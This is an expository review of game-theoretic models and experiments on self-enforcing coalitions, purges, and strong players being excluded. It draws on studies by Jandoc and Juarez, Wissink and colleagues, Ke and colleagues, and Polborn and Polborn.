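In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) had students play the game for money in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. No player had a majority alone, but any two had one together, and in every pair the stronger player could remove the weaker. The theory therefore predicts that all three stay together, as it does for powers of 3, 4 and 5.

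The subjects were 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii, in eleven sessions of 6 to 15 people. They watched a video explaining the rules, took a quiz and then played 14 or 15 games. The experimenters formed new groups and drew new powers for every game. The first two games were unpaid practice. Each group then played for $5 a game, but the last game was worth $20 in three sessions and $50 in five. Players learned how much the last game was worth only just before playing it.

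As in the 2008 model, players drawn at random proposed coalitions, the members voted in turn, and a majority of the current power could eliminate everyone left out. The game ended when only one player was left, and that player took the whole pot. It also ended when everyone in the current group accepted a proposal to stop there, or when each of them had made a proposal and none had passed. In either case, the members divided the pot in proportion to their powers.

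An accepted pair could therefore end the game and share the money, whereas in the theory an unequal pair never lasts. In the experiment, a weak player who joined a stronger one could at least hope that the stronger player would agree to stop.

If all three stayed together, they received $1, $1.75 and $2.25. If the players with 20 and 35 stopped as a pair, they received $1.82 and $3.18. Players earned nothing for belonging to a coalition that later broke up, so impatience can't explain why a weak player would accept a pair. But the display may have encouraged the mistake by listing, next to each possible coalition, what its members would earn if it turned out to be final.

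All three players stayed together in about 30 per cent of the early paid games (the third to the eighth) and about 40 per cent of the later ones. An appendix lists how games ended after each opening proposal. If the three powers opened equally often, these figures imply that a single player took the whole pot in about 58 per cent of the early games and 46 per cent of the later ones, while a pair shared it in about 12 and 11 per cent. The most common result is thus the one Tullock described, although it became less common with practice.

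By the same estimate, the player with 45 was left out of the final coalition in roughly four games out of ten, although the theory predicts that this player is always included. The player with 35 took everything in about a third of the games, and the player with 45 did so in about a fifth. One would expect these results if the two weaker players often removed the strongest and the stronger of the two then removed the other, as short-sighted A and B do.

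The players' votes on the opening proposals show where the theory goes wrong. The table gives the share of votes in favour, calculated from the acceptances and refusals that Jandoc and Juarez report as percentages of all votes.

| Voter's power | Keep all three | Pair with a weaker player | Pair with a stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | – | 40% |
| 35 | 84% | 91% | 35% |
| 45 | 94% | 100% | – |

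In theory, players always accept the first two kinds of proposal and always refuse to pair with a stronger player. The acceptance rates in the first two columns are close to this prediction, but the last column shows that players accepted a pair with a stronger player more than a third of the time. The player with 20 accepted about equally often whether the partner had 35 or 45.

Stronger players took advantage of this. The player with 35 first proposed a pair with the weakest player 73 per cent of the time, and the player with 45 first proposed one of its two possible pairs 67 per cent of the time. Only the player with 20 usually proposed keeping all three (60 per cent). Proposing a pair with the weakest player earned the player with 35 an average of $2.84, compared with $1.80 for proposing all three. If the pair was refused, the proposer lost little, because the game continued and often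 ended with all three together. A strong player who understands the game perfectly will therefore propose a pair even if only a few opponents are likely to mistakenly accept.

A small number of short-sighted people can make one-person rule common. Jandoc and Juarez sorted their subjects by the pattern that best fitted their choices. About 44 per cent followed the theory, 33 per cent played to exploit short-sighted opponents, and 23 per cent were short-sighted themselves. From the early games to the later ones, the short-sighted group shrank from 29 to 19 per cent, and the group that followed the theory grew from 41 to 55 per cent.

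Some of the weak players who accepted a pair may have been trusting their partner rather than failing to look ahead. When the player with 35 proposed a pair to the player with 20 and it passed, the stronger player then took everything 70 per cent of the time. Accepting was therefore worth about 55 cents on average to the weaker player, and refusing about 77 cents. But in the later games 39 per cent of these pairs lasted, and accepting was worth about as much as refusing (71 cents against 72), though the number of such pairs is small. People who draw a new power in every game have some reason to spare a weaker partner, because they hope others will spare them when they are the weaker one. That reason applies less to members of a real junta, whose powers don't change so often.

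It is less clear whether larger sums make people more careful. Averaged over sessions, all three players stayed together in 62 per cent of the last games played for $50 and in 40 per cent of those played for $5 or $20. This difference is not statistically significant when each session counts as one observation (p = 0.26), but a regression on individual games shows a clear effect of the $50 pot. Only 18 groups played for $50, and all three players stayed together less often for $20 than for $5. The evidence for learning is better because it comes from comparing many games within the same sessions.

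With three contenders of unequal power, none of them dominant, the theory always predicts that everybody stays, so no choice of powers for three players could have shown weaker contenders excluding the strongest for fear of a later purge. Such an exclusion requires a weak player to turn down a stronger partner who would remove them next, and the weakest players in the experiment did this about 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence of fear, but it also means that D, with a power of 8, would have had a fair chance of getting A to accept an offer. Four players with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 8 would make a sharper test, because far-sighted players would remove the strongest and short-sighted ones would put the strongest in sole charge.

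### Strong players who lose out when nobody can purge anyone

Since the 1950s, psychologists and sociologists have watched strong players lose out in laboratory games that involve no purges. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow argued that the strongest member of a group of three tries to dominate the others, and that the two weaker members will join forces if together they can control the strongest. A year later, W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the idea with a version of the board game pachisi. Each roll of the die moved all three players, but one player multiplied the roll by 3 and the other two multiplied it by 2. Without a coalition the player with 3 was bound to win, but two players could agree on how to divide the prize and add their multipliers together.

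The player with 3 ended up in a coalition in 29 per cent of cases, and the players with 2 in 86 and 85 per cent, according to the 2021 review *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* by Wissink, van Beest and colleagues. Psychologists call this pattern "strength is weakness".

Harold Kelley and A. John Arrowood suggested in 1960 that the result came from confusion. In some rounds of the original experiment, the strong player could beat the other two together, so strong players may have got used to thinking they didn't need a partner. Another suggestion was that the weak players joined forces because they thought it unfair that the strong player won whenever nobody formed a coalition. Neither explanation works for games in which no player can win alone, yet the pattern appears there too.

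William Gamson's 1961 theory does cover such games. He assumed that people expect a share of the prize proportional to what they bring to the coalition. A strong partner therefore expects more than a weak one, so players look for the winning coalition with the least total strength. For short-sighted A and B, this leads to the same choice as proportional sharing. But Gamson treats the proportions as a norm of fairness that people can depart from when they bargain, whereas in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues they are fixed, and nobody can offer to take less. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restated Caplow's and Gamson's theories in a general mathematical form.

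Wissink and colleagues tested this explanation with landowners who had 4, 3 and 2 acres. A developer would pay €100,000 for at least 5 acres, so any two of the three could sell, and extra land added nothing to the price. The owner of 4 acres had no real advantage over the owner of 2, since each needed one partner and could choose between two. All three players made an offer at the same time, naming a partner and a division of the money. They then saw all the offers, and each chose one that included them. If two players chose the same offer, the deal was done. Otherwise they played another round.

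In the first study, 156 psychology students played in 52 groups of three and earned a bonus of 10 euro cents for each 1,000 they gained in the game. In the second, the researchers recruited 80 groups on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, and paid a bonus of 5 US cents for each 1,000.

| Coalition | Students (52 groups) | Online (80 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 acres | 67% | 65% |
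| 4 and 2 acres | 29% | 27.5% |
| 4 and 3 acres | 4% | 7.5% |

The owner of 4 acres was in 33 per cent of the coalitions in the first study and 35 per cent in the second, compared with the 67 per cent expected if players chose partners at random. (The article's text also gives figures of 19 and 15 per cent, but these don't match its counts of the coalitions.) Each group played only once, so the result doesn't depend on experience with the game. Older studies suggest that the effect weakens when people play many times.

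Strong and weak players both contributed to the strong player's exclusion. In their opening offers, the students with 4 acres asked for 60 per cent of the money on average, those with 3 acres for 57 per cent, and those with 2 acres for 42 per cent. Weak players also avoided the strong one before seeing any offer. Of the 61 students with 2 acres, 55 made their first offer to the owner of 3 acres. In a third study, 320 people imagined negotiating for parties with 3, 2 and 2 seats, where 4 seats made a majority. Those with 2 seats expected the largest party to open by claiming 62 per cent of the budget and the other small party to claim 53 per cent. Only 61 per cent of them approached the other small party first, a milder preference than in the landowner game.

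In the deals that went through, the strong landowners left their weaker partners a generous share. Among the students, the owner of 2 acres received 46 per cent from a partner with 4 acres and 43 per cent from a partner with 3, whereas strict proportions would have given 33 and 40 per cent. Presumably the strong players who found partners were the ones who had asked for less, and the opening offers support this. Taking the two studies together, the owner of 4 acres got into the coalition in 20 of the 32 groups where they asked for less than the owner of 3 acres did, but in only 17 of the 72 where they asked for more. When both asked for the same, the owner of 4 acres got in only 8 times out of 28, so they did well only when they asked for strictly less. Because the players chose their own offers, these comparisons don't prove that a lower demand would have helped everyone.

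The landowners had no reason to fear a later purge, because the game ended once two of them agreed and they received what they had agreed. The results support the assumption that contenders prefer partners who demand less, which is part of why D is excluded, but they don't test whether A is afraid of D. A landowner who is left out for demanding too much can ask for less, but that would not help D against a far-sighted A. Even if D, at power 8, offered A half of everything, A would refuse, because D could remove A the next day and take that half too. Ke and colleagues' experiment is closer to D's problem, because a strong partner in it can reopen the division of the prize after the coalition has won it.

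## Agreeing on shares before the coalition forms

D could try to win A's support by offering A a larger share of the prize instead of asking for trust. D is an unattractive partner both because D would take a large share and because D could remove A after they have won. D can't change either in the basic model, where shares depend on power and promises aren't binding. Changing these assumptions one at a time separates their effects.

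### Equal shares

Suppose every member of the ruling coalition receives the same share, whatever their power. A strong partner then costs no more than a weak one, and members want as few partners as possible. (Unlike in Jandoc's models, winning adds nothing to anyone's power here.)

When the contenders have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, equal shares don't help D, the strongest. In any pair or trio that D joined, D would still remove the other members, so {3, 4, 5} still rules.

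When four contenders have powers of 10, 11, 12 and 13, who is excluded depends on the sharing rule. The total is 46, so a winning coalition needs more than 23. No pair lasts, but all four trios win and hold together, because no member of any trio is stronger than the other two combined. Under proportional sharing, the trio with the least total power rules, which excludes the contender with 13. Under equal sharing, each member of a ruling trio gets a third, so no contender has a reason to prefer one trio they belong to over another. One contender is still excluded, but it could be any of the four.

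The same change shortens the range in which D is certain to lose. If A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, proportional sharing gives D nothing when D's power is between 5 and 12, while equal sharing gives D a chance up to 9. At 8.5, for example, B and C together still outweigh D, and each gets a third whether they join with D or with A. So between 5 and 9, some trios would be safe from D, and proportional sharing keeps D out of them only because D would get a larger share. Above 9, no trio is safe from D, so accepting a smaller share doesn't help D.

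### What an enforceable contract would change

Now suppose the contenders can sign contracts about shares, enforced by someone outside the group, such as a court or a bank that holds the money. A gets paid even if D later throws A out, so A no longer has to worry about how strong D will be after the victory. D can also choose how much to offer, because shares no longer depend on power.

If A, B and C rule without D, at least one of them, say A, gets no more than a third. D and any one of the others have a majority, so D can offer A slightly more than a third and keep nearly two thirds. B and C might then make A a better offer, and D might turn to B instead. Some counteroffer can beat any division, so the outcome depends on who signs first. But D needs only one partner, while a contender who wants to avoid D needs two.

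Such contracts would hurt C in the three-person group {3, 4, 5}. Any two members can win there, so C has no similar advantage, and A can safely join B against C once a contract protects A from B. C would then be in the same weak position as the strongest landowner in the experiments by Wissink and colleagues. Binding agreements on shares therefore help a strong contender whom the others avoid out of fear, but they can hurt one who is included only because the others fear each other.

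### Seven votes or nine

Ke and colleagues tested whether binding shares bring a strong player back into the coalition. They ran the experiment with 240 participants at Wuhan University between December 2017 and May 2018. The figures below come from their 2021 working paper; the final version appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2022.

Players were in groups of four. Three weak players had 4 votes each, and one strong player had 7 votes in half the sessions and 9 in the others. The strong player needed one weak player to form a majority, while the three weak players could form one together. D is in the same position, with 10 against 3, 4 and 5.

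The researchers varied when the players fixed their shares:

- With binding shares, each player proposed a majority coalition together with a division of the prize. Everyone then saw the proposals that included them and voted for one. A proposal passed if all its members voted for it.
- With later shares, the players first formed a coalition in the same way, but without a division. Its members then proposed divisions among themselves. A division passed if everyone who would receive something voted for it and these voters held more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. They could leave a fellow member with nothing.
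- In the third version the players also fixed shares later, but they could attach a written message to their proposal for a coalition. Nothing forced them to keep a promise they made in it.

After a failed vote, the game had a 5 per cent chance of ending with nothing for anyone. Each condition had 40 participants, who played 15 rounds with new groups and roles each time. Participants were paid for one randomly chosen round, in which the prize was worth 96 yuan, about three hours' wages for a student research assistant.

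The two-thirds rule makes the difference between 7 and 9 votes matter. In a pair with 7 and 4 votes, two thirds of the total is 7.33, so the strong player needs the weak one's consent. In a pair with 9 and 4, two thirds is 8.67, and the strong player can take everything. Under simple majority rule, the strong player could take everything from a partner with 4 votes whether it had 7 votes or 9.

To predict the outcome, Ke and colleagues used the Shapley value, which measures how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one when players join one by one in random order. The strong player does this when joining second or third, which happens in half of all orders. Each of the three weak players does it in a sixth of them. These values are the same whether the strong player has 7 or 9 votes, so with binding shares the two extra votes should make no difference.

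If shares are set after the coalition forms, players have to consider their Shapley values inside the coalition they join. A weak player can expect half the prize in a pair with the 7-vote player, because each needs the other's consent, but nothing in a pair with the 9-vote player. Three weak players together can expect a third each. Weak players should therefore prefer joining the strong player when that player has 7 votes, and joining one another when the strong player has 9.

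A pair with the 9-vote player can still be an equilibrium, because a weak player who switches their vote to the weak trio achieves nothing unless the other two also vote for it. But if several players can change their votes together, only the weak trio is stable.

| When players fixed shares | Strong player's votes | Strong player and one weak player | Three weak players | Strong player in the winning coalition | Average share, strong | Average share, weak |
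|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 7 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 86% | 57% | 14% |
| In advance | 9 | 94.5% | 4.1% | 95% | 64% | 12% |
| Later | 7 | 89.1% | 6.8% | 93% | 47% | 17% |
| Later | 9 | 37.0% | 50.7% | 49% | 32% | 22% |
| Later, after messages | 7 | 90.7% | 8.7% | 91% | 56% | 14% |
| Later, after messages | 9 | 35.4% | 59.9% | 40% | 26% | 24% |

(The last three columns are estimates from a regression. The few remaining coalitions had more members than they needed.)

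When players agreed on shares after the coalition formed, a strong player with 7 votes was in 93 per cent of winning coalitions, and one with 9 votes was in only 49 per cent. There was no drop when they agreed on binding shares beforehand. The 150 games in each condition come from 40 people in two sessions, so they are not independent, but the drop is much too large to be explained by a few unusual participants.

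The opening proposals show that weak players drove the change. When the strong player had 9 votes, weak players opened by proposing a two-player coalition with that player 72 per cent of the time when shares were binding and 18 per cent of the time when shares were decided later. The difference remained when Ke and colleagues controlled for participants' risk attitudes, gender, and measured altruism and trust.

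Strong players seem to have noticed the problem too. When they had 9 votes and shares were settled after the coalition formed, 27 per cent of their opening proposals were to keep all four players together, compared with 3 per cent under binding shares. In a group of four, the 9-vote player needs two others to pass a division, so it cannot dictate the shares alone. But weak players who received a quarter of the prize in such a group could get a third each by forming a coalition of their own, and only 7.5 per cent of the coalitions that formed included everyone.

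Weak players had less to fear from the 9-vote player in practice than in theory. Those who formed a pair with a strong player received 26 per cent of the prize on average, although the strong player could have left them nothing. Only 43 per cent of the strong players in these pairs offered nothing. The others must have given their partners a little under half on average, if their offers passed as made. Weak players in these pairs still did worse on average than three weak players who stayed together, who got a third each, but they did much better than the Shapley values imply. That may be why more than a third of the winning coalitions were such pairs.

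At 7 votes, a weak player paired with the strong player got 34 per cent when shares were binding and 49 per cent when the division came later. When shares are binding, weak players can compete for the strong player's vote by offering to accept less. When the division comes later, they can't commit to accepting less, and the weak member has a veto once the pair has formed. The strong player's average share fell by about ten percentage points as a result, though the fall is not statistically significant.

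### Promises that nobody enforces

The strong player could use messages to promise a fair division. Ke and colleagues looked at the messages that members of winning coalitions had attached to their proposals, and counted a promise as broken if the sender later proposed a division worse for the others than the one promised.

| Sender | Messages that named a division | Broken | Share the sender asked for in the message | Share the sender later proposed to take |
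|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player with 7 votes | 62 | 61% | 55% | 63% |
| Strong player with 9 votes | 41 | 56% | 49% | 70% |
| Weak player facing 7 votes | 126 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Weak player facing 9 votes | 161 | 3% | 38% | 40% |

Strong players broke more than half of their promises in both cases, but those with 9 votes broke them by a wider margin, typically asking for about half the prize and then trying to take 70 per cent. They were not included in winning coalitions more often when messages were allowed. They were in the winning coalition 40 per cent of the time with messages and 49 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

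Messages can work only if enough strong players are honest. Suppose a fraction h of the 9-vote players keep their promises exactly and the rest take everything. A promised share of s is worth h × s to a weak player, who can expect a third by joining the other weak players. The strong player must therefore promise at least 1/(3h). If two thirds of strong players are honest, promising half the prize is just enough. If fewer than a third are honest, even a promise of the whole prize is too little. Ke and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which people dislike lying in proportion to the square of what they gain by it, so even players who care about honesty may take more than they promised.

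Of the 9-vote players who named a division and ended up in a pair, 45 per cent kept their promise. If the rest had taken everything, a weak player would have needed a promise of about three quarters of the prize to expect the third available elsewhere. Some of them left their partner a share, so the promise needed was smaller. But weak players paired with a 9-vote player in this condition still received only 29 per cent on average, less than they could get elsewhere, so those who ignored the messages were right to do so.

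Messages were more useful to the 7-vote player. Weak players promised to accept less to win the strong player's vote, and their average share in these pairs fell from 49 to 38 per cent. They also broke some of these promises, but the strong player risked little by believing them, since the worst likely outcome was an equal split.

All groups changed after every round, so nobody could gain from a reputation for keeping promises. Factions that deal with one another for years might keep their promises more often, but a strong faction about to remove its last rival has little use for a good reputation afterwards.

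Ke and colleagues suggest that constitutions can make promises to weaker partners credible. Puerto Rico voted for American statehood in 2012 and 2017, and they argue that the US Constitution made joining a much stronger partner acceptable because it protects small states and is hard to change. They contrast this with Taiwan, which China promised a high degree of autonomy in 1981 without any institution that could hold the Chinese government to the offer. The comparison is only an illustration of the argument, not a test of it, because the two cases differ in many other ways, including the political system the smaller territory would join.

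### What the experiment tests

When shares were decided later, the 9-vote player joined fewer winning coalitions than a weak player (49 against 73 per cent) but earned more on average (32 per cent of the prize against 22), because strong players usually took a large share when they did get in. This income advantage almost disappeared when players could send messages. A contender who cares about average income might accept being excluded more often in return for larger shares, but that would be less attractive if exclusion meant prison or death, as it often does in a real purge.

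Comparing 7 with 9 votes tests whether people avoid a partner who can dictate the division. It doesn't test the 2008 model, which predicts the same outcome for both under majority rule. If the weak players' powers differ even slightly, say 4, 4.1 and 4.2, they can hold together as a trio and exclude the strong player in both cases. If their powers are exactly equal, the trio isn't self-enforcing and all four players stay, again in both cases. The strong player's 93 per cent success at 7 votes would therefore count against the model if the experiment had used the model's rules.

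The reasoning behind the model fits the results much better. Suppose the first elimination needs a simple majority and any later one needs two thirds, as in the experiment. When the strong player has 7 votes, a pair made up of the strong player and one weak player is self-enforcing, and its 11 votes make it lighter than the weak trio, which has 12. When the strong player has 9 votes, the pair isn't self-enforcing and the weak trio rules. These coalitions formed most often in the experiment. The experiment supports the idea that people look for partners who can't turn on them, and shows that a stricter rule for later expulsions can make a strong contender acceptable.

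### Partners whose votes cost too much

A contract removes the fear of a later purge, but a strong player may still be left out because they would demand too large a share. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, modelled this problem with players who each have one vote and are strong if they have a good fallback should talks fail, such as a creditor in a bankruptcy who knows that a liquidation would pay them well.

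In one example, three players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which is final if it passes. If it fails, talks break down with probability 1/3; otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random. If talks break down, the first two players get nothing and the third gets 1/2.

A player votes for a proposal if it offers at least what they expect from refusing. In equilibrium, this minimum share is 1/4 for each of the first two players and 1/3 for the third, whose refusal is less risky. A proposer needs one other vote and chooses the player who will accept the smallest share, so the first two players always choose each other. The third player gets a share only when randomly selected as the proposer, which happens a third of the time, and then keeps 3/4. The third player therefore averages 1/4, while each of the others averages 3/8.

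The third player would do better with no fallback at all, because all three would then be in the same position and expect 1/3 each. Like a contender who disarms to become an acceptable ally, this player gains by giving up an advantage. But here the others exclude the player only to save the difference between 1/3 and 1/4, not out of fear, since the player can't take anything back after the vote.

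If every player has to agree, a good fallback becomes an advantage again. The third player then expects 2/3 of the prize and the others 1/6 each, because nobody can replace the third player with someone who would accept a smaller share. Miller and colleagues prove that when agreement requires fewer than all votes and the first proposal passes, the player with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff.

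Their experiment in Bilbao, with 240 students in groups of three, partly supports this. The players divided 100 tokens, with fallbacks of 20 each, or 0, 20 and 40, or 0, 0 and 60. Under majority rule, the others included the player with the highest fallback significantly less often. But this player earned significantly less on average only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. Players with high fallbacks who received an offer under majority rule were not offered noticeably more than others, so proposers seem to have mostly avoided these players instead of offering them more.

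Unanimity protected the player with a fallback of 60 tokens, but it delayed agreement. Only 38 per cent of first proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 79 per cent under majority rule. Proposers offered this player 51 tokens on average, less than the player would get if talks broke down.

A player can become a more attractive coalition partner by sending a negotiator who will accept a smaller share. Miller and colleagues describe a model by Harstad in which districts elect representatives who then form a majority and divide tax revenue. A representative who is keen on a public project will join for less than one who is content without it. Voters therefore tend to choose a keen representative when a small majority is enough, so as not to be left out, and a reluctant one, who will get a better deal, when the project needs broader support.

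Whether a stronger contender must be given a larger share also depends on what other people think strength entitles them to. In *Strength-is-weakness*, Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 915 groups of three and found that the exclusion of strong players depended on whether their resources gave them a legitimate claim. A strong contender may therefore be able to join for a smaller share by changing what their power seems to justify, without giving up any of it. This would not help D at 10, because the others would still fear D.

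### When everyone can sign

*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) treated coalition formation as a possible source of waste, even among fully informed people who can write binding agreements. One might expect everyone to join one large coalition when contracts are enforceable and cooperation creates something new to share. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) separated whether such a coalition lasts from whether it forms at all.

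In Heitzig's model, players sign agreements that can later become part of larger ones, as when two countries link their carbon markets and then join a wider market together. The members of each new agreement share the gain it creates. Cancelling an agreement also cancels every larger agreement built on it.

An agreement that includes everybody lasts once it is reached, even if any single member can cancel an agreement they belong to. This is because players who would gain by cancelling after everyone has joined could have cancelled one step earlier, and so would not have signed the final agreement.

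Heitzig proves that everyone ends up in one agreement if there are only three players, if the players care little enough about the future, or if their disagreements over shares are small compared with what each gains from full cooperation. In other cases, patient players may hold out for a better position, because their final shares depend on the positions they occupy when they sign. Using an earlier, looser definition of a worthwhile move, Heitzig found a four-player example in which two pairs form and dissolve in turn forever. The current definition rules out cycles on a fixed schedule, but it is not known whether the players could cycle at random.

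These results hold only if including everyone produces a gain. A, B, C and D are fighting over a fixed prize, so each additional coalition member reduces what is left for the others. With enforceable contracts, D would then have a good chance of ruling with one partner, but the two would have no reason to keep the remaining contenders.

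## When removing a rival is a fight that can be lost

In the models so far, the larger side always wins with almost no losses, so A doesn't dare to help B expel C. But real coups can fail, and the smaller army sometimes wins. If A had a fair chance against B in the fight after C's expulsion, joining B might be worth the risk.

Economists often model such fights with a formula in which a side with power a beats a side with power b with probability aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ). The exponent m sets how much an advantage in power counts. A side with twice the power wins two times out of three when m is 1, and four times out of five when m is 2. As m grows, the stronger side becomes practically certain to win, as in the 2008 model.

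### When everyone has to fight anyway

Suppose that A, B and C, with powers 3, 4 and 5, must fight until one of them has the whole prize. When m = 1, A wins a three-way fight with probability 3/12, or 1/4. If A and B first fight C together, they win with probability 7/12, and A then beats B with probability 3/7, so A's overall chance is still 1/4. B's chance also stays at 1/3, so the alliance makes no difference to either of them.

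When m is 2, A, B and C have chances of 18, 32 and 50 per cent in a three-way fight. If A and B fight C together, they win 66 per cent of the time (49/74). If they win, they fight each other, and A beats B with probability 9/25. Overall, A's chance rises from 18 to 24 per cent and B's from 32 to 42 per cent, while C's falls from 50 to 34 per cent.

A gains from allying with B even though B will certainly turn on A afterwards. The ratio of A's chance to B's is 9 to 16 with or without the alliance, so allying multiplies both chances by about 1.3. They gain by pooling their strength, because 7 squared is 49, while 3 squared plus 4 squared is only 25. Skaperdas (1998) showed in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* that two of three contenders ally exactly when the contest has increasing returns of this kind, and that the weaker ones tend to ally against the strongest. A and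 B do so here because allying with C would give A only a 21 per cent chance and B only 35 per cent.

Tan and Wang (2010) report in *Coalition formation in the presence of continuing conflict* that with four contenders, the first fight always has two sides. Usually, either the three weaker contenders fight the strongest, or the strongest and the weakest fight the middle two. An earlier version, *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Rivalry*, also reports that sometimes no arrangement of coalitions is an equilibrium.

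An alliance of everyone else may fail to remove the strongest contender. When D, with power 10, faces A, B and C at m = 2, D would win a free-for-all two times out of three. If the other three unite, D still wins 41 per cent of the time. If they beat D and A and B then ally against C, the overall chance of winning is 14 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C, so D is still the most likely winner.

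### When they could have stayed at peace

In these models the contenders can't leave things as they are, whereas in the 2008 model A, B and C can keep their shares by doing nothing. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) combines that option with fights that can be lost. Three contenders start with shares proportional to their power. Two of them may agree to attack the third, or one may attack another alone, in which case the third can join either side or wait. The losers of each fight drop out, and the winners' power stays the same.

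No pair of unequal contenders lasts in this model unless m is exactly 1, when fighting and sharing give the same expected payoff. If m is above 1, the stronger partner attacks because their chance of winning exceeds their share, and if m is below 1, the weaker partner attacks for the same reason. A contender who joins an alliance therefore has to survive two fights.

The table gives the results for powers 3, 4 and 5 with m = 2. The first row shows shares of the prize, and the other rows show chances of winning all of it.

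| What happens | A (3) | B (4) | C (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| A and B attack C | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| A and C attack B | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| B and C attack A | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| C attacks B, A waits | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| C attacks A, B waits | 10% | 46% | 45% |

As in the 2008 model, A turns down an alliance with B, though it would leave A only about a percentage point worse off. Peace still fails because B and C both do better by attacking A together than by keeping their shares, so A, the weakest contender, is the likely victim. C can also gain by acting alone against either A or B, since the third contender does better by waiting than by helping the victim.

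For these powers, peace fails at every m above 1, but the likely victim changes as m rises. B stops wanting to join C against A when m reaches about 2.8, because B's chance against C in the second fight is then too small. When m is between about 2.8 and about 3, C still gains by attacking B alone while A waits. When m is above about 3, B can attack C and count on A's help.

In that last case, A helps B because peace is no longer an option. With m at 4, A's share under peace is still 25 per cent. Once B has attacked C, A has a 19 per cent chance of winning if it joins B and a 15 per cent chance if it waits, since it would then probably have to face C alone. A therefore joins, which raises B's chance to 60 per cent and lowers C's to 21. B's attack has forced A into an alliance it would otherwise have refused, and C, the strongest contender, loses the most.

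Polborn and Polborn prove that this happens with any three contenders of unequal power, none as strong as the other two combined, if m is high enough. To stay together, the three therefore need a rule that stops B from starting a fight alone, as well as near-certain victory for the larger side. In the 2008 model, B needs A's vote, and A can vote to keep everyone.

This comparison assumes that peace lasts if nobody attacks now. Polborn and Polborn also consider games in which the contenders get several chances to attack, in any fixed or random order that guarantees each at least one turn. A distribution of power that is unstable with one chance to attack remains unstable in all of these games. Extra chances can make peace harder to keep, because a contender who expects a later attack has less reason to refuse an alliance now.

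### Fights that destroy part of the prize

When a fight to remove a rival can be lost, a winning pair is more likely to last. This can make a weak contender more willing to join the pair, so the risk of losing does not protect everyone.

Suppose the larger side still always wins, but each fight destroys 40 per cent of what is left of the prize. Take three contenders with powers 2, 4 and 5. If fights destroyed almost nothing, all three would stay together, as contenders with powers 3, 4 and 5 do, because the contender with 2 would fear being removed next by the one with 4. When each fight destroys 40 per cent, the contenders with 2 and 4 can defeat the strongest and keep 20 and 40 per cent of the original prize. The contender with 4 would not then attack the one with 2, because a second fight would leave only 36 per cent to take. The contender with 2 therefore joins the attack on the strongest,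 since it can safely keep its 20 per cent, up from 18 at peace.

The same loss from fighting can help D when A, B, C and D have 3, 4, 5 and 8. Without that loss, D is excluded only because A fears that D would remove it next. If each fight destroys 30 per cent of the prize, D would have 51 per cent after joining A to remove B and C, but only 49 per cent after also removing A. D therefore spares A, so the loss protects A as a contract would. A gets 19 per cent by joining D, compared with 17.5 per cent by joining B and C.

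It doesn't work at 10, because A then gets a larger share with B and C even if D poses no danger. A, B and C still gain by removing D unless the fight destroys more than about 45 per cent of the prize.

Polborn and Polborn give an example in which the destruction caused by fighting puts the weakest contender at risk. The powers are 1, 4 and 5, m is 2.2, and a fight destroys more when the two sides are evenly matched. The strongest attacks the weakest while the middle contender waits, and the two survivors then stay at peace because a fight between them would destroy too much. By the formula in the example, the strongest ends with about 52 per cent on average and the middle contender with about 44, more than each would have at peace.

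They present the same three powers as stable when fights cost nothing, which doesn't seem right. The strongest could attack the middle contender and win both fights 60 per cent of the time, compared with a 50 per cent share at peace. The weakest would wait, since waiting gives it a 3.5 per cent chance and helping the victim gives it 2.3 per cent. So the cost of fighting seems to affect who gets attacked rather than cause the war. Their condition for when a bystander joins also contains a factor that doesn't follow from the payoffs. The small regions of peace on their maps need recalculating, although the examples with 3, 4 and 5 above don't depend on that condition.

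Costs and the fear of losing matter less to a contender who likes risk. Polborn and Polborn point out that a contender who dislikes risk may prefer a certain 45 per cent of the prize to a 60 per cent chance of all of it. The certain share presumably looks even better to a ruler who faces execution after losing a fight.

### When power has to be exerted

So far, each contender has brought all of their power to every fight without giving anything up. In Esteban and Sákovics's (2002) *Olson vs. Coase*, contenders choose how hard to fight. Effort is a burden to whoever exerts it, and allies can't bind each other to a particular amount, so each can leave the work to the other.

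Suppose three equally strong contenders fight for a prize worth 1, and each bears a cost equal to half the square of its effort. If all three fight at once, each makes an effort of 0.47 and wins a third of the time. Each contender's expected payoff after costs is 0.22.

Now suppose two of them first fight the third together. If they win, they must fight each other, and a place in that second fight is worth only 0.375 after costs. The outsider gets the whole prize by winning once. Each ally also benefits from the other's effort. In equilibrium, each ally exerts an effort of only 0.22, while the outsider exerts 0.50. The allies have two thirds of the potential power but win only 46 per cent of the time. Each ally's expected payoff is 0.15, and the outsider's is 0.41.

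Esteban and Sákovics find no distribution of power among three contenders in which two of them would each want to ally with the other. The outsider always gains when the other two ally. These results are numerical, because the formulas were too long to compare directly. In a second model, the three have equal power and two of them share an interest in the outcome to some degree. An alliance still doesn't benefit those two unless their interests coincide completely.

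This reverses the result of Skaperdas and of Tan and Wang. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, reports that the problem is called the "paradox of alliance formation", in which allies have less to gain from winning than a lone opponent does and rely on each other's efforts. The paradox protects a strong contender more when rivals would have to recruit soldiers or spend money for each fight than when their tanks are already in the capital.

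Esteban and Sákovics mention an earlier result of theirs in which allies divide the prize without a second fight. Alliances may then form, at least when the third contender is much weaker than the other two together. So even avoiding the second fight may do little to unite weak contenders against a strong one.

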